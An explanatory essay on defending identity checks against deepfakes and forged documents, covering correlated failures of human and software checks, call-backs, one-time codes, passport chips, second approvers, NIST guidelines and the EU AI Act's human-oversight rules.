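If two checks each miss 20% of forgeries, the share that gets past both is 4% plus 16% multiplied by the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0.25 doubles that share from 4% to 8%, and a correlation of 0.5 raises it to 12%. A second check can therefore catch far fewer of the forgeries the first one missed than its own accuracy suggests.

Measuring the correlation on a laboratory collection of forgeries may also make the human and software checks look more independent than they are, because fraudsters can try pictures on a few friends and on free face recognition software, then send one that fools both.

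A bank can make its checks less likely to fail together by basing them on different evidence. Two clerks who look at the same forged selfie can both accept it. If one clerk looks at the selfie and another calls the customer's registered phone number, the fraudster needs control of the phone as well as a good picture. Even these checks are not fully independent, since a thief who steals a bag may get both the licence and the phone.

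### Three views on where people belong

One view is that people should keep the main role in identity checks, but organisations should select, train and rotate them more carefully. Checkers vary greatly in ability, a few minutes of training can help, and neither selection nor training needs much new equipment. This approach is most convincing at a counter, where AI can't change the applicant's face. It is much less convincing for uploaded selfies, because even super-recognisers could tell whether a face was real only 57% of the time.

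Others, including the EINSTEIN Consortium, would let software decide the clear cases and send people the doubtful ones, so that a few skilled examiners could take their time over each. The examiners would not see a forgery that the software accepted with confidence, unless the bank also sent them a random sample of accepted selfies. Such a sample would rarely stop a particular fraud. If ten of 10,000 selfies were forged, a sample of 100 would have about a one in ten chance of including any.

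The most radical view is that nobody should treat a face or a voice as proof of identity when the stakes are high. Calling the person back on a known number remains useful as generators improve, because a better voice clone does not help a fraudster answer that person's phone. A fixed procedure also makes it easier for junior staff to refuse a request, since a finance clerk who calls back every director who asks for a payment isn't accusing any of them of being fake. The case for this view depends on how well the alternative procedures work, and all of them can fail.

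### Reading the chip in a passport

The chip in a modern passport holds the owner's details and photograph, along with a digital signature that the issuing country creates with a secret key. A passport reader checks the signature with the matching public key. If a forger changes a letter of the name or swaps the photograph, the signature no longer fits the data. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* call for this kind of check on the strongest class of identity evidence, including a chain of signatures that leads back to an authority the checker already trusts.

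As long as the signing key stays secret and the cryptography is not broken, the signature shows that the data came from the issuing country, but not who is holding the passport. A traveller with her sister's passport would pass, and so would someone with a morphed photo that a passport office had accepted and signed. NIST therefore requires a separate check of the holder, such as comparing faces or posting a code to a confirmed address. Some digital identity documents on phones address this by requiring the owner to unlock them, for example with a PIN, but a fraudster who knows the PIN can unlock them too.

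Das and colleagues add that chips need special readers and don't suit many remote checks. Chips are also vulnerable to relay attacks, in which a fraudster passes messages between the reader and a genuine chip somewhere else.

### Calling back on a known number

In a call-back, the worker ends the call and rings the person on a number the organisation already had. The quality of the fake faces and voices doesn't matter, because the fraudster isn't on the new call. A call to headquarters would therefore have exposed the Arup fraud.

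A call-back fails if the number came from the fraudster, either in the suspicious message or through an earlier request to update the employee's contact details. It can also fail if the fraudster has taken over the real number, for example by persuading the phone company to move it to another SIM card (a SIM swap). NIST recommends checking whether a number has recently moved to a new user or device. A help desk could also refuse to call any number changed in the past week, but that would delay employees who had just bought a new phone.

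### Codes

Relatives or colleagues can agree on a secret word to use if one of them calls with an urgent request. This costs nothing and works even against a perfect voice clone. But people forget words they never use, and a frightened parent may not think to ask for it. If someone gives the word to an impostor, the impostor can use it until they change it.

A one-time code avoids that last problem. The organisation sends it to an address or phone number it has already confirmed, and the person reads it back or types it in. NIST requires at least six random digits, so a single guess has at most a one in a million chance of being right, and the code stops working once someone has used it. Sending the code by post also slows fraudsters down and makes it harder for them to attack thousands of people at once. But NIST warns that relatives and close associates can intercept the letter, and a fraudster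 may arrange to have the victim's mail forwarded. Fraudsters can also claim to be from a victim's bank and persuade the victim to read the code aloud.

A code has to be secret, not just obscure. Questions about a mother's maiden name or an old address don't meet this standard, because a fraudster can often find or buy the answers. Temoshok and colleagues forbid using such questions to verify identity.

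### A second approver

A company can require two people to approve every large payment or change of bank details. This protects it when one employee believes a fraudster, provided that the other contacts the supposed sender separately. If the second approver only asks the first whether the request is genuine, or joins the same fake video call, the two will nearly always make the same mistake.

Requiring two approvers also makes bribery more expensive, though the approvers can still collude. The rule is hardest for small firms to follow, because the only other person with authority may be the director whom the fraudster is imitating.

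### Appearing in person

The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues require applicants for the highest level of assurance to attend an on-site session with a trained agent, who must also collect a biometric such as a fingerprint. The agent may appear on a screen at a kiosk, as long as the organisation controls the place and the equipment. This makes sense because a fraudster at home can feed a deepfake into the video call, but would have to tamper with the kiosk to do the same there.

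An in-person check stops a digital face swap but not a lookalike with a borrowed passport. It therefore works best with a chip check and, where the organisation has a fingerprint on file, a fingerprint comparison.

### Who pays for stricter procedures

Checks that don't rely on faces help people whose faces have changed after surgery, serious illness or a gender transition. Software and a clerk may both fail to match such a customer to their photo, but the customer can still unlock a digital licence or send back a code.

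The same checks exclude others. A homeless applicant may have no postal address where a code can be sent, and someone who shares a phone with relatives can't keep a texted code private. People who lost their documents in a fire or a war have no chip to read. Appearing in person is hard for people who live far from an office or can't easily travel.

For such cases, NIST recommends "trusted referees", staff with extra training who can consider other evidence, such as documents that explain a recent change of name. The applicant may also bring someone to vouch for them. That person must prove their own identity to at least the same level, so an accomplice who vouches for an impostor leaves their own verified name on record.

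These exceptions bring back human judgement, often with weaker evidence than usual, and a fraudster can also claim to have lost every document. If a referee takes over after an automated fraud check fails, NIST requires the provider to tell the referee what went wrong. A bank could also limit the size of transfers from a new account until its owner has provided stronger evidence. Such a limit seems better than refusing everyone without papers, though honest customers in difficult circumstances would get a worse service for a while.

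### Documents that arrive as uploads

Many clerks check pictures that applicants upload, not the documents themselves. Das and colleagues describe OnlyFake, an underground service that sold realistic images of passports and driving licences for about $15 each. Its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000 of them.

It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, suspects that OnlyFake mostly filled in templates with ordinary editing tools and used AI for details such as portraits and signatures. He tried a range of public image generators and found that they could copy the general look of a document but not its structure or the traces of how it was made. Real documents combine several printing methods and materials, and some inks have a grainy glitter that is hard to reproduce digitally.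 Vinogradov concludes that people may overestimate the threat from fully generated documents. He based this on expert inspection of selected examples, so his results can't be used to estimate how often a bank clerk would spot a generated document.

His conclusion is also less reassuring for a clerk who works from uploaded images. An expert with the document in hand can feel raised letters, tilt a hologram and use an ultraviolet lamp. A compressed phone picture loses most of this evidence even when the document is genuine, so a forger doesn't have to reproduce it. Vinogradov suggests that untrained people find fake documents harder to judge than fake faces, because they see faces every day but rarely look closely at a passport. This is plausible, though he did not test it.

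The main change for these staff is that they may see many more believable forgeries, which now take little money or skill to make. Examining the picture more closely is unlikely to be enough. NIST requires automated document scanners to photograph the document live to confirm that it is physically present, and recommends such software to support staff who inspect documents remotely. Providers must also check the details against a reliable source, such as the agency that issued the licence. Invented details would fail that check, but details copied from a real person would pass, so the bank would still have to confirm that the applicant is that person.

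Bank statements and payslips are even easier to forge because they usually have no physical security features. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (2026) used forged tax forms, payslips and account statements that kept the layouts and amounts of genuine records but had different names and addresses. The files also contained some inconsistent identifiers, which a careful reviewer could find by comparing documents, without any skill at spotting AI. A fraudster can correct such slips, however, so a lender would be safer getting the records directly from the bank or employer.

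### What the US guidelines require

The guidelines by Temoshok and colleagues cover people who deal with US government information systems over a network, including employees, contractors and members of the public. They don't by themselves bind a private bank or a company's help desk.

NIST's rules on "remote attended" checks apply when an applicant proves their identity to a trained agent over a secure video link. The applicant must stay in view at every step, and the picture must be good enough for the agent to inspect the document and compare faces. Agents must have a way to flag possible fraud and must learn to look for signs of manipulated video, including long delays, poor synchronisation and uneven skin tone. A bad connection can also cause some of these signs.

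NIST's guidelines allow face recognition software to match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 comparisons and to reject the right person at most once in 100. They set no pass mark for human agents, so the provider decides what counts as good enough in the agents' yearly test. An agent who accepted 14% of impostors, as the Sydney officers did, would not breach any numerical limit. Comparing that 14% with the software limit is a little unfair to people, since tests of software often use random strangers and the Sydney researchers chose the most similar student they had.

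At the lower two of NIST's three assurance levels, an agent's comparison of faces can be the only check that ties the applicant to the document. At the middle level, NIST requires the provider to record whether it relied on a visual comparison or a code sent by post. With that record, the provider can at least find the affected accounts later if one method turns out to be unreliable.

### What the EU AI Act covers

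The EU AI Act regulates AI systems, not identity checks as such, so a help-desk worker who judges a caller by ear is outside its rules on human oversight. Those rules, set out in the European Commission's *Article 14*, apply only to "high-risk" systems. The people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, ignore or reverse its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them to stay aware that they may rely on it too much. This requirement may have little effect, because labels influenced people in face-matching experiments even when researchers told them to ignore the labels.

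The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from a security camera. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not cover most of the software that supports ordinary identity checks. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, excludes biometric systems whose sole purpose is to confirm that people are who they claim to be. The European Commission gives unlocking a phone, logging in to a bank account and calling a bank's customer service as examples.

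At borders, whether a system counts as high-risk depends on what it is used for. According to the European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, the high-risk category includes live facial recognition that identifies travellers by comparing camera feeds with stored records. It does not include software that only checks a travel document, such as by reading its chip or looking for a morphed photo. The same morph detector becomes high-risk if officials use it to examine a visa or asylum application. A gate that only compares a traveller with their passport photo is probably not high-risk either, though the document's examples don't settle this.

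Details of the classification could still change. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, still expect the guidelines to influence regulators. The oversight rules for these systems do not yet apply. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amendment moved their start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

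Regulators will then have to decide how to test whether oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist can confirm that an officer has a button to overrule the software. To find out whether the officer would press it at the right time, a regulator would have to slip wrong matches into the officer's work and count how many they caught.
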